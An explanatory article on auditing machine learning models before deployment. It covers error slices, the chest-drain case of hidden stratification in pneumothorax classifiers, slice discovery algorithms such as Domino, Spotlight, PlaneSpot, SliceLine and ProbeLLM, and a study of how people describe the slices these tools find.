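# Human Review in the Cycle of Developing, Auditing and Fixing AI Models Before Deployment

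## What are systematic failure modes, and what is the develop, audit and mitigate cycle?

A machine learning model learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. Because accuracy is an average, a model with high accuracy can still fail repeatedly on one kind of input, such as photos taken at night or patients with an unusual form of a disease. A kind of input is a *systematic failure mode* if people can describe it in words, the model fails on it far more often than usual, and the failures recur on new examples.

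Development teams look for these failures in a repeating cycle. They train a model, audit it (search for its weaknesses), change something to remove or contain what they found, and audit it again before release. Software can do much of the searching, but people still do most of the interpretation. They propose what a cluster of errors has in common, check whether that is right, and decide which failures matter. Most of the controlled research is on classifiers, which are models that assign an image or a text to a category, and the basic vocabulary comes from that research.

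### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a classifier that names the road sign in a photo is tested on 10,000 photos and makes 500 errors, so its accuracy is 95%. The numbers are invented, but the scenario follows one in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people interpret a model's errors. Suppose also that 400 of the photos show stop signs in snow, and that the classifier gets only 240 of those right, an accuracy of 60%. These photos are 4% of the data but account for 160 of the 500 errors, almost a third. The error rate on the other 9,600 photos is about 3.5%.

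The 95% overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. A classifier that spread its 500 errors evenly would get the same score but make only about 20 of them on snowy stop signs. Overall accuracy also changes little when the problem gets worse. If accuracy in snow dropped from 60% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall to 94.6%.

A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a property, like the snowy stop signs. An *error slice* is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on the data as a whole. The shared property is essential because a subset made by picking out the 500 mistakes would have terrible accuracy but give a developer nothing to act on. An error slice contains only photos the team already has. Calling snow a systematic failure mode is a stronger claim, since it covers photos that nobody has taken yet. Testing that claim requires a *holdout set*, which is data the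 team kept out of both the training and the search for errors.

How much worse is "clearly worse"? Johnson and colleagues use a *performance gap*. Write f for the model, D for the test data and Φ for the group that somebody suspects:

Gap(f, Φ) = accuracy of f on D − accuracy of f on Φ

The model underperforms on Φ if Gap(f, Φ) > τ, where τ is a threshold the team picks. For the snowy stop signs, the gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Johnson and colleagues set τ at 0.2, so by their threshold the model would underperform on snowy stop signs.

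The threshold and the comparison group are both judgements about what matters. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an algorithm for finding error slices, required a difference of ten percentage points and compared the slice with everything outside it, rather than with all of D. For a small slice this hardly changes the gap, which in the example here would be 36.5 points instead of 35. But if a slice makes up half the data, with 60% accuracy inside it and 100% outside, the gap is 40 points against the data outside and only 20 against all of D. The contents of D matter at least as much. In their own study, Johnson and colleagues included only photos of one kind of object in D, which in the example would mean comparing snowy stop signs with all stop signs. If the classifier's accuracy on all stop signs were only 62%, snow would not be the problem.

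Computing the gap is easy once someone has thought to check for snow. But image collections seldom record the weather, and no simple rule extracts it from the pixels. People can look through the mistakes by hand, but this is slow. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues show all 155 mistakes that a standard image model made when detecting cars and ask readers to find a trend, which is harder than it sounds. A *slice discovery method* automates this search by proposing error slices without a list of groups to check. Most such methods rely on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents each input so that similar inputs lie close together. Errors that cluster in one region of the embedding may belong to the same slice.

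### A real case: collapsed lungs and chest drains

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows up plainly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that reproduced a well-known published system on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present, and scored the classifier on each group separately.

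The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen film with pneumothorax a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.0. The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with the published result, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model's pneumothorax diagnoses were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

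A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax, so the model did best where it was least useful. It did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, a hospital that saw only the overall score would have had no warning of this weakness. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for cases where a category contains unrecognised subsets and the model's performance differs between them.

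Slices fail for different reasons. The classifier seems to have learned to look for the drains that often accompany pneumothorax instead of the condition itself. Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by training a model to detect neckties on photos in which neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together. The model correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Other slices fail because examples are rare or labels are unreliable. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also identify visual subtlety as a cause. A hip-fracture model they tested caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The right fix depends on the cause. More photos of snow may well help a classifier that has seen little snow, but more X-rays from the same hospitals would contain the same drains.

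Later researchers have used this case to test their methods. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) ran a slice discovery method on two public X-ray collections, and the slices it returned differed in how many patients had drains. This helped explain a previously observed difference in how well pneumothorax classifiers perform on men and women. When the team balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant.

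The failure is not inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained on 124 separately labelled findings. It scored 0.986 on simple pneumothorax without a drain and 0.981 overall. This is encouraging, but most of the authors work for the manufacturer, the test films came from the same population as the training films, and only 65 test films showed a simple pneumothorax without a drain.

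Newer models still have this problem. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five text-generating models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy, 69.8%, but found only 38% of 432 pneumothoraces. Lingshu, with 62.0% overall, found 67% of them. A buyer who chose by overall accuracy would have picked the wrong model for this diagnosis. Two other models found none and explained their wrong answers in fluent anatomical detail, but their overall accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which already gave reason to doubt them.

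### The steps of the cycle

The table follows the road-sign classifier through one develop, audit and mitigate cycle. The reviewer is whoever interprets, tests or ranks the findings, and may be a developer, a domain expert or an affected user.

| Step | In the example | Who usually decides | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | The team trains the classifier on its road photos | Developers | Gaps in the data turn into failures that later steps have to catch |
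| Search | A tool flags a group of similar photos with many errors | Software, with settings that a developer chose | A missed slice reaches the public without anyone knowing of it |
| State a hypothesis | A reviewer writes: "fails on stop signs in snow" | Reviewer | The team chases a problem that does not exist, or the wrong version of a real one |
| Confirm | The team measures the gap on fresh photos of snowy stop signs | Reviewer, who sets the threshold | A false alarm leads to a needless fix; a false all-clear leaves the failure in place |
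| Rank | The team weighs snow against its other confirmed failures | Developers and domain experts | A harmless failure takes up the time that a dangerous one needed |
| Mitigate | The team adds snowy photos and retrains, or keeps the system out of snowy regions | Developers and managers | Accuracy drops somewhere else |
| Retest | The team repeats the snow test and all older tests, then searches again | Software runs the tests; a person judges the results | A fix that only seems to work goes through |
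| Release or repeat | Someone accepts the failures that remain, or sends the model back | The person responsible for the product | Road users meet the failure first |

Some of these mistakes are easier to catch than others. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if somebody tests it. This test, called *confirmation*, checks on examples that played no part in forming the hypothesis that the gap is real and large enough to matter. If the team skips it, the error can do more harm. Johnson and colleagues point out that a company that tries to fix its model's performance in snow, when the model has no such weakness, wastes the effort and may even make the model worse for other groups. A slice that the search missed is harder to catch because no later step is designed to find it.

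Ranking failures depends on values as much as on measurement. Sorting them by number of errors would push the patients without drains down the list because they are the minority, even though they are the ones in danger. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, showed four practitioners the findings of an audit of a shopping assistant. One started with the most frequent kind of failure, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy, fairness and policy violations, however rare.

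*Mitigation* is any change meant to remove a failure or limit its harm. It doesn't have to change the model itself. For example, developers can add a filter or decide not to sell the product in snowy places.

### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have worked this way for decades. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international certification body for software testers, describes the routine: reproduce the failure, find the defect, fix it, test that the fix worked, and test that it broke nothing else. The syllabus reserves "confirmation testing" for the check after the fix, whereas in model auditing, as described here, confirmation comes before the fix and establishes that there is something to fix. A *regression test* is a test from an earlier round that the team runs on every new version to see whether an old failure has come back. The practitioners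 Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to use audit findings this way, replaying a successful attack after each mitigation.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) explicitly applies the loop to language models with a tool called AdaTest. The analogy with software debugging has limits. One crash proves that a program has a defect, but a classifier that misreads one snowy stop sign may only have made one of its ordinary errors, so evidence of a systematic failure has to be an error rate over a group of inputs. There is also usually no faulty line of code to correct. Developers change a model's behaviour by training it further, which can alter its answers to unrelated inputs. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a fix often overcompensates at first, so retesting is necessary.

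### Why look before deployment?

A team that finds the snow problem before release can still do everything in the mitigation row. It can send cars out to collect winter photos, retrain from scratch, or delay the launch in cold regions, and nobody depends on the system yet. After release, the team has fewer options. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that deployed systems must be corrected too quickly to allow full retraining. That is a little too strong, since a company can withdraw the product while it retrains, but withdrawal is costly and companies avoid it.

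Waymo's robotaxis illustrate the late version of the cycle, in which a fix is retested on public roads, here around school buses. In December 2025 the company filed a recall over a software fault that could lead its cars to pass stopped school buses, and told the US road safety regulator that every affected car had received the fix by November 17 of that year. On November 6, 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing the regulator's filing, reports that a majority of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo reports no citations since March. Without a public total, outsiders cannot calculate a rate of incidents.

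Preventing harm and keeping options open are better reasons to audit a model before release than cheaper repairs. A popular argument for early testing is that a defect costs far more to repair the longer it stays in the system. Software engineers have made this claim since 1976, but Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found no evidence of the effect in 171 software projects. All the projects used the same development method, and neither the claim nor the study concerned retraining a model.

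Developers also need to audit a system after release, because a holdout set collected before launch doesn't capture later changes in the system's data and use. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the data a system receives can drift from the data its developers tested, that users change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and that people find unplanned uses for it.

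## How do algorithms find the regions where a model is weak?

A search tool for the road-sign classifier receives 10,000 labelled photos and the classifier's answers, and has to find the 400 photos of stop signs in snow even though nobody recorded the weather. Most tools take one of three approaches. Some group photos that look alike and share an error, leaving the task of naming the groups until afterwards. Others search combinations of recorded attributes, such as sign type and time of day. The newest generate their own test inputs and test further wherever the model fails.

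### Clustering errors and naming the clusters

Domino, the algorithm by Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps: embed, slice and describe.

Domino embeds the photos with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a photo of a snowy street lies near the words "a snowy street". This tends to sort photos by properties that people have words for, and it lets Domino look up words for a cluster later. CLIP suits everyday photos, but for chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate embeddings on X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports.

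The slicing step has to find photos that are similar and also share an error. Ordinary clustering ignores whether the classifier was right. An obvious remedy is to attach the size of the error to each embedding as one more number, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the hundreds of other numbers drown it out. Domino instead fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that every photo came from one of several clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. Fitting the model means choosing all of these to maximise the log-likelihood:

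L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of photos in cluster j. The other factors measure how likely a photo from that cluster is to have photo i's embedding zᵢ, true label yᵢ and prediction ŷᵢ. The fitting procedure estimates how strongly each photo belongs to each cluster, recalculates the clusters from their probable members, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

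The exponent γ sets the trade-off between similarity and shared errors. At γ = 0, Domino ignores labels and predictions and clusters photos by appearance alone. Suppose a misread photo fits two clusters equally well in appearance and true label, but the classifier gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the photos in one cluster and 30% in the other. At γ = 1, the odds are 2 to 1 that the mixture model places the photo in the first cluster. At γ = 10, the value used in the published experiments, they are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the photos in a cluster share an error but no visible feature, and to raise it if the clusters look coherent but the classifier performs well on them. Someone therefore has to look at the results even in this automatic step.

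Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of true labels. A cluster of stop signs that the classifier mostly calls yield signs would have a large difference. But if a cluster contained 50 stop signs mistaken for yield signs and 50 yield signs mistaken for stop signs, the difference would be zero, even though every prediction was wrong. Domino reduces this risk by starting each cluster almost entirely with photos that share the same label and the same prediction.

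Domino describes a cluster by averaging its embeddings and subtracting the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. Subtracting "stop sign" from "stop sign in snow" should leave something close to "snow". Domino then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder, but it can only choose from a list that its user prepared. For ImageNet, a large photo collection, the list contained "a photo of" followed by each of 10,000 common words. On everyday photos, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of the failures the researchers planted, depending on the type of failure.

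Domino's slicing step builds on an earlier tool. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for one bad region at a time instead of dividing up all the data. Their tool takes its embedding from the last hidden layer of the model under audit, meaning the internal numbers from which the model computes its answer. It also uses each example's *loss*, which is higher the more wrong the model's output is. A spotlight is a sphere in the embedding space. Photo i gets a weight kᵢ, which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge, and the algorithm moves and resizes the sphere to maximise the weighted average loss:

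Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum size S, the spotlight could shrink onto the single worst photo. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set S at 2% of the data, which is a total weight of 200 photos for the road signs. After finding one region, the tool reduces the losses there and searches again.

On a face classifier, the first three spotlights picked out side views, young children, and shadowed or partly hidden faces. On a model that rates product reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently called negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed this, because those with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a furious complaint with a four- or five-star rating. On chest X-rays, the team recognised two patterns, a letter R at the side of the film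 and very high contrast, but lacked the radiology expertise to interpret the other spotlights.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which reduces the model's embedding of each image to a point on a two-dimensional map, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. The tool adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, clusters the points, and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. The snowy stop signs would score 0.4 × 160 = 64, and a cluster of 20 photos that are all misclassified would score 1 × 20 = 20. A person can also inspect the map directly. Plumb and colleagues did this for several large image collections and found that many known failures formed small or oddly shaped clumps that a standard clustering algorithm would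 be unlikely to return.

These algorithms can use the audited model's own embedding or an outside one such as CLIP, but either can miss failures. A classifier that never learned to represent snow may place its snowy photos far apart, and d'Eon and colleagues warn that a biased representation can hide an important failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that CLIP, which learned from the web, may miss failures on underrepresented groups. In their tests on everyday photos, the trained classifier's own embeddings did almost 15 percentage points worse than outside ones. The gap was much smaller for failures that came from a misleading correlation, like the chest drains, which makes sense because a model that relies on drains has to represent them.

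Spotlight and PlaneSpot don't name the clusters they find, so the reviewer has to. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this, using clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot.

### Checking combinations of known attributes

If someone has recorded the sign type, weather and time of day for each photo, a computer can calculate the model's accuracy for each combination. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a table of 16 loan applicants. The model is correct for 81% of the applicants, 100% of the seven women, 67% of the nine men and 50% of the four men aged 30 to 50. Each of these groups, or slices, is defined by recorded attributes, so nobody has to guess what its members have in common.

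The example also suggests two difficulties. An accuracy of 50% among four men means two errors, which could easily be due to chance. The number of combinations also grows so fast that ten attributes with ten values each give about 26 billion, including those that leave some attributes unspecified.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, an early attempt to deal with both. Slice Finder can train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by one attribute at a time. This is simple, but it puts each photo in only one slice, even though a stop sign can be both snowy and badly lit. Slice Finder can instead use a *lattice search*, which starts with single attributes, then adds a second and a third, and allows slices to overlap.

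In a search this broad, chance alone can make some slices look weak. If a classifier made errors at random on 5% of photos, and a tool checked 1,000 slices of 100 photos each, about 28 slices would have at least twice the average error rate. Slice Finder therefore tests whether the errors in a slice are significantly larger than those outside it, and corrects for the number of slices it has tested.

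Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder stops once it has found the requested number of slices, so there may be worse ones that it never reached. It also skips a slice if a broader one already qualifies. If "snow" qualifies, Slice Finder won't return "stop signs in snow", even if the stop signs are where most of the trouble is. SliceLine replaces these rules with a single score:

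score = α(ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error in all the data, n is the number of examples and |S| is the number in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate, and the second penalises a small slice. The weight α sets the balance between them. Sagadeeva and Boehm mostly used 0.95.

The snowy stop signs have an error rate of 40%, eight times the overall 5%, and make up one twenty-fifth of the data. Their score is

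0.95 × (8 − 1) − 0.05 × (25 − 1) = 6.65 − 1.20 = 5.45

Compare a slice of 20 photos that the classifier gets wrong every time. Its error rate is 20 times the average, but it makes up only one five-hundredth of the data:

0.95 × (20 − 1) − 0.05 × (500 − 1) = 18.05 − 24.95 = −6.90

SliceLine returns only slices with positive scores, so it would drop the second one. That may be a mistake if the 20 photos show a sign that warns of a level crossing. At α = 0.99 the small slice ranks higher, scoring 13.8 against 6.7 for the snowy stop signs. But SliceLine would still drop it, because by default a slice must contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is more, which here means 100 photos. Anyone worried about rare but dangerous failures therefore has to change both settings.

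Setting α too low is worse. At α = 0.5, the formula simplifies to ½ × (n / |S|) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1). This is never positive, because no slice can contain more than all the errors, so the user would get an empty list. Yet Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two terms as balanced at 0.5, and their listing of the algorithm gives it as the default.

SliceLine can guarantee that it finds the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination. This works because adding a condition can only remove photos. A narrower slice never has more photos, or more errors, than a broader slice that contains it. Two invented cases show how the tool uses this to prune the search:

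- Only 80 photos show fog. "Fog at night" can't have more than 80 either, which is below the minimum of 100, so SliceLine skips all combinations that include fog.
- Yield signs account for 1,200 photos and 25 errors. No combination that includes yield signs can have more than 25 of the 500 errors, and with so few errors no slice can score above zero at α = 0.95. SliceLine skips these combinations too.

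Once it has a list of good candidates, the tool also skips any combination whose best possible score is below the lowest score on the list. It has to prune by these upper limits because the error rate can rise as a slice gets narrower. For example, a model may have a low error rate in snow overall but a high one on stop signs in snow.

On a data set with 192 million rows and about 76 million distinct attribute values, only 209 values were frequent enough to keep. SliceLine then searched combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Pruning works less well if attributes are strongly correlated, because even combinations of many attributes then describe large groups. On three other data sets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four attributes, so the guarantee covered only combinations up to that length.

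SliceLine also works on images if they come with suitable records. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies it to slices such as men almost completely hidden behind something. *HiBug2* (2025) likewise enumerates combinations of attributes and prunes those with too few images. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER starts from sentences that mention attributes linked to errors and treats the images without those attributes as candidate slices. All these methods need the relevant attribute to be available in some form. For example, if nobody recorded snow, SliceLine might return "stop signs in January" instead of "stop signs in snow", or return nothing.

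### Building slices from the model's own concepts

A phrase from CLIP or an entry in a table describes the inputs a model failed on, but it may have little to do with why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by auditing *concept bottleneck models*, which first estimate whether each concept on a fixed list is present and then predict the label from those estimates alone. A skin-cancer model of this type might estimate "dark skin" and "asymmetry" before predicting whether a lesion is a melanoma.

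In such a model, an auditor can overwrite a concept and see how the prediction changes. CB-SLICE does this for every validation example the model got wrong. It sets each concept to "absent" and to "present", measures how far the predicted label shifts, and keeps the concepts with the largest average effect for each class. It then clusters the misclassified examples by the model's scores for those concepts. As in Domino, the clustering step balances similarity against a shared pattern of error, but here the examples in a cluster should have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. Finally, CB-SLICE overwrites the concepts again and describes the slice using the ones that would move an example out of its cluster.

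Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known failures better than earlier tools on several benchmarks. Its descriptions also refer to quantities that the model used, whereas phrases from CLIP may not. But CB-SLICE works only if the developers have built a concept bottleneck model, which usually requires concept labels for the training data. Because CB-SLICE clusters only mistakes, its slices don't show how often the model succeeds on similar inputs.

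A bottleneck model can make systematic errors even when its concept predictions are correct, although CB-SLICE rests on the claim that such errors must come from those predictions. Suppose the road-sign classifier were a bottleneck model. It might fail to recognise "octagonal" because snow covers the edge of a sign, in which case it needs to get better at recognising octagons. But it might also recognise "octagonal" and "snow-covered" correctly and still choose the wrong label because it rarely saw the two together in training, in which case it needs to get better at handling the combination. Reviewers could tell these cases apart by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones, which CB-SLICE already has.

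### Writing new test inputs

A fixed set of examples suits a language model poorly because users can type anything. Free-text output also makes it unclear which attributes to slice by, a problem Godfrey and colleagues still listed as open in 2025. Alternatively, one model can write test questions for another.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) organises the questions as a tree and explores it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The tree starts with questions from an existing benchmark. A second language model, the generator, writes new questions based on earlier ones, and the program records whether the target model answers them correctly. The generator works in two modes. In Macro mode, it sees a representative sample of the questions so far and must write one on a different topic. In Micro mode, it makes a small change to an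 existing question, such as replacing a name, to find out whether a failure recurs.

The program has to divide a limited number of questions between promising and neglected parts of the tree. It does so by choosing the question with the highest value of

failure rate + β √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of new questions based on this one, N is the same count for its parent in the tree, and β sets how much the program favours unexplored questions. Suppose β = 1 and N = 12. A question that led to 6 failures in 10 attempts gets 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. A question that led to 1 failure in 2 attempts gets 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the program tries that one next. Its failure rate is lower, but two attempts are little evidence.

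If the generator gets the reference answer wrong, a correct reply from the tested model counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues therefore restrict ProbeLLM to questions with definite answers and give the generator web search and a Python interpreter to check them. These measures make the failures more credible, but the restriction leaves out much of what people use language models for, such as advice and work with long documents.

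ProbeLLM then clusters the failures. It embeds each question together with a description of the error, since embedding the question alone would mostly group failures by topic. To describe each cluster, a language model receives a few typical failures and some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. These pairs help show where the failure stops. For example, if a model can multiply four-digit numbers but not five-digit ones, "bad at arithmetic" would be too broad a description.

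When the search started from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash got 38% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong and Llama-3.1-8b got 86% wrong. Because ProbeLLM searches for questions that a model gets wrong, these figures measure how successful the search was, not how often either model fails in ordinary use. They are also a poor basis for ranking the models, since each was tested on different questions.

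ProbeLLM's generator does not itself change during the search. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train theirs by *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a model tries things out and learns from rewards. A "questioner" looks at a photo and writes questions about it, and the target model answers them. A third model, the verifier, judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Leaving out scaling constants, the questioner's reward is

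R = Δ · V · (1 − C) − (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how different the question is from earlier ones. A valid question with Δ = 0.8 scores 0.8 if the target gets it wrong and 0 if the target gets it right. An invalid question scores −1. Without Δ, the questioner could find one weakness, such as counting, and keep asking "How many...?" Δ falls if a question resembles earlier ones that the target got wrong on the same photo, or if it opens with words that the questioner has used often.

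Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,000 everyday photos. They report that training moved the questioner towards finer visual details and new combinations of skills, and so exposed new failures. Their comparison methods show why variety needs its own reward. The model being tested wrongly answered 32.2% of the valid questions from an untrained questioner. Fine-tuning the questioner on existing collections of known weaknesses raised this to 37.0% but made the questions less varied.

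Differences this small are hard to interpret because a model also did the scoring. Human judges agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, which overstates it, because if a third of the answers were wrong, a judge that approved every answer would still be right two thirds of the time. A person should check at least a sample of the reported failures before a team acts on them.

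### How well do the searches work?

To score a search tool, researchers need to know what it should find, so they usually plant a failure themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from everyday photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, they made one kind of example rare in the training data, introduced a misleading correlation, or gave one group wrong labels. They then hid the group labels, ran the tool, and calculated its *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a returned slice that belong to the planted one. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. For misleading correlations in everyday photos, however, sorting examples by true label and prediction worked better.

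Precision-at-10 is also easy to pass because it doesn't measure how much of a failure the tool finds. A tool that returns ten snowy stop signs, all photographed at night, gets a perfect score even if it misses the ones in daylight, and a reviewer might conclude that darkness is the problem. Plumb and colleagues therefore also measure coverage. In their main test, a planted failure counts as found if the tool returns slices that are each at least 80% images from that failure and together contain at least 80% of its images. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted failures found.

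They ran this test on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, where they controlled every feature and could rule out other failures. They then repeated it on real photos, with both thresholds lowered to 50%. Barlow is an older tool based on decision trees.

| Tool | Discovery rate, generated shapes | Discovery rate, real photos |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
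| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

All four tools did much worse on real photos, even though the test was more lenient. The order of Domino and Spotlight also reversed, partly because CLIP suits photos better than drawings of squares. A good result on one type of data is therefore weak evidence that a tool will do well on another. When a model had several failures, the tools found a smaller share of them and often merged two or three into one slice. Most of the tools also did poorly on narrowly defined failures. Real models probably have many failures, some of them narrow, so the tools may well find a smaller share in practice than in the published tests.

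Tests with planted failures can't measure how well a tool finds unknown ones. When a tool finds a real weakness in real photos that nobody planted, the test doesn't count it as a success. Researchers also can't count false alarms without a list of every meaningful group on which the model is weak. Planted failures may be unusually easy to describe, since researchers define them with attributes that the data set already records. Plumb and colleagues created theirs by mislabelling training images, and say it is an open question whether natural failures behave the same way. *GH-ESD* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks mainly cover the classification of whole images and simple misleading correlations, and introduces a benchmark called GESD for models that have to locate individual objects.

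Even a correctly identified slice can exaggerate how badly a model fails. These tools look for errors, so they tend to return the examples in a group that the model handles worst. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model with 90% accuracy on zebras with people. A tool that returned only the 10% it got wrong would make the accuracy look like zero. A tool could also return just the 160 misread stop signs in snow and leave out the 240 that the classifier got right. Reviewers can measure the real gap only at the confirmation step, when they test the classifier on fresh photos.

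Some failures occur in situations that the data doesn't include. If the 10,000 road photos had all come from a warm country, Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot and SliceLine could not reveal a weakness on stop signs in snow. D'Eon and colleagues stress that their tool can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that a model has none, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that finding no errors may give developers a false sense of security. Tools that write their own tests can go beyond the data, but they are limited by the generator's knowledge and materials. The questioner that Jain and colleagues trained generates questions but not photos, so it could not ask about snow unless someone gave it a photo of snow.

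## Can people say correctly what a discovered slice shows?

Clustering tools such as Domino and PlaneSpot give a reviewer a set of photos. Before a team can act on the set, someone has to look at it and write a *hypothesis*, a statement of which group the model underperforms on. Researchers who built such tools mostly didn't check whether these hypotheses were true. They described the top few images in each slice themselves, or counted how many images fitted a description, and took a good fit as a sign that the tool worked.

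Johnson and colleagues ran what they believe was the first study of whether slice discovery tools help people form correct hypotheses. About half of the hypotheses were correct, and the number of photos that matched a hypothesis barely predicted whether it was correct.

### What the participants did

The team trained a standard image model to recognise 91 kinds of everyday object and planted no failures in it, so its errors were natural. They picked five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of errors as a baseline, 60 slices in all. In every error, the model had missed an object that was in the photo.

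Fifteen computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning each described 12 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses, three per slice. Participants didn't know which tool had produced a slice. They first saw 40 random photos of the object and the model's accuracy on it. Then, for each slice, they saw a fixed grid of 20 photos with the errors outlined in red. They wrote a description, clicked on every photo that matched it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

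Johnson and colleagues instructed people to describe a single concept, clearly enough for another person to apply it to a new photo. They added the single-concept rule after a pilot in which people joined two ideas, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The instructions gave "small tennis rackets" as an example of a bad description, because it's unclear how small a racket must be, and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children" instead.

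### How the team checked the hypotheses

Suppose a participant wrote "people feeding a giraffe". To estimate the model's accuracy on such photos, the team used CLIP to rank the giraffe photos by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. Finding every match for all 180 hypotheses would have taken too long. A written guide settled doubtful cases. For this description, a photo had to show a person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have some in its mouth. The labellers didn't know which tool a hypothesis came from or how often the model had erred on the photos.

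The team scored only 136 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each of the other 44, too few to estimate accuracy. Hypotheses about rare groups were probably the most likely to be excluded, and rare failures can be dangerous. The group sizes in the paper's appendix are slightly inconsistent, but they suggest that 16 or 17 of the 60 hypotheses were excluded for each tool and about nine for the baseline.

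A hypothesis counted as correct if the model performed more than 20 points worse on photos that matched it than on a comparison set. For broccoli, the comparison set was the 100 photos that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". CLIP seems to favour clear, typical views, which are easier for the model. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of those 100 photos but in only 58% of all photos that contained it. CLIP had also helped choose the matching photos, so the team didn't compare them with all the broccoli photos, because doing so could have hidden a real gap.

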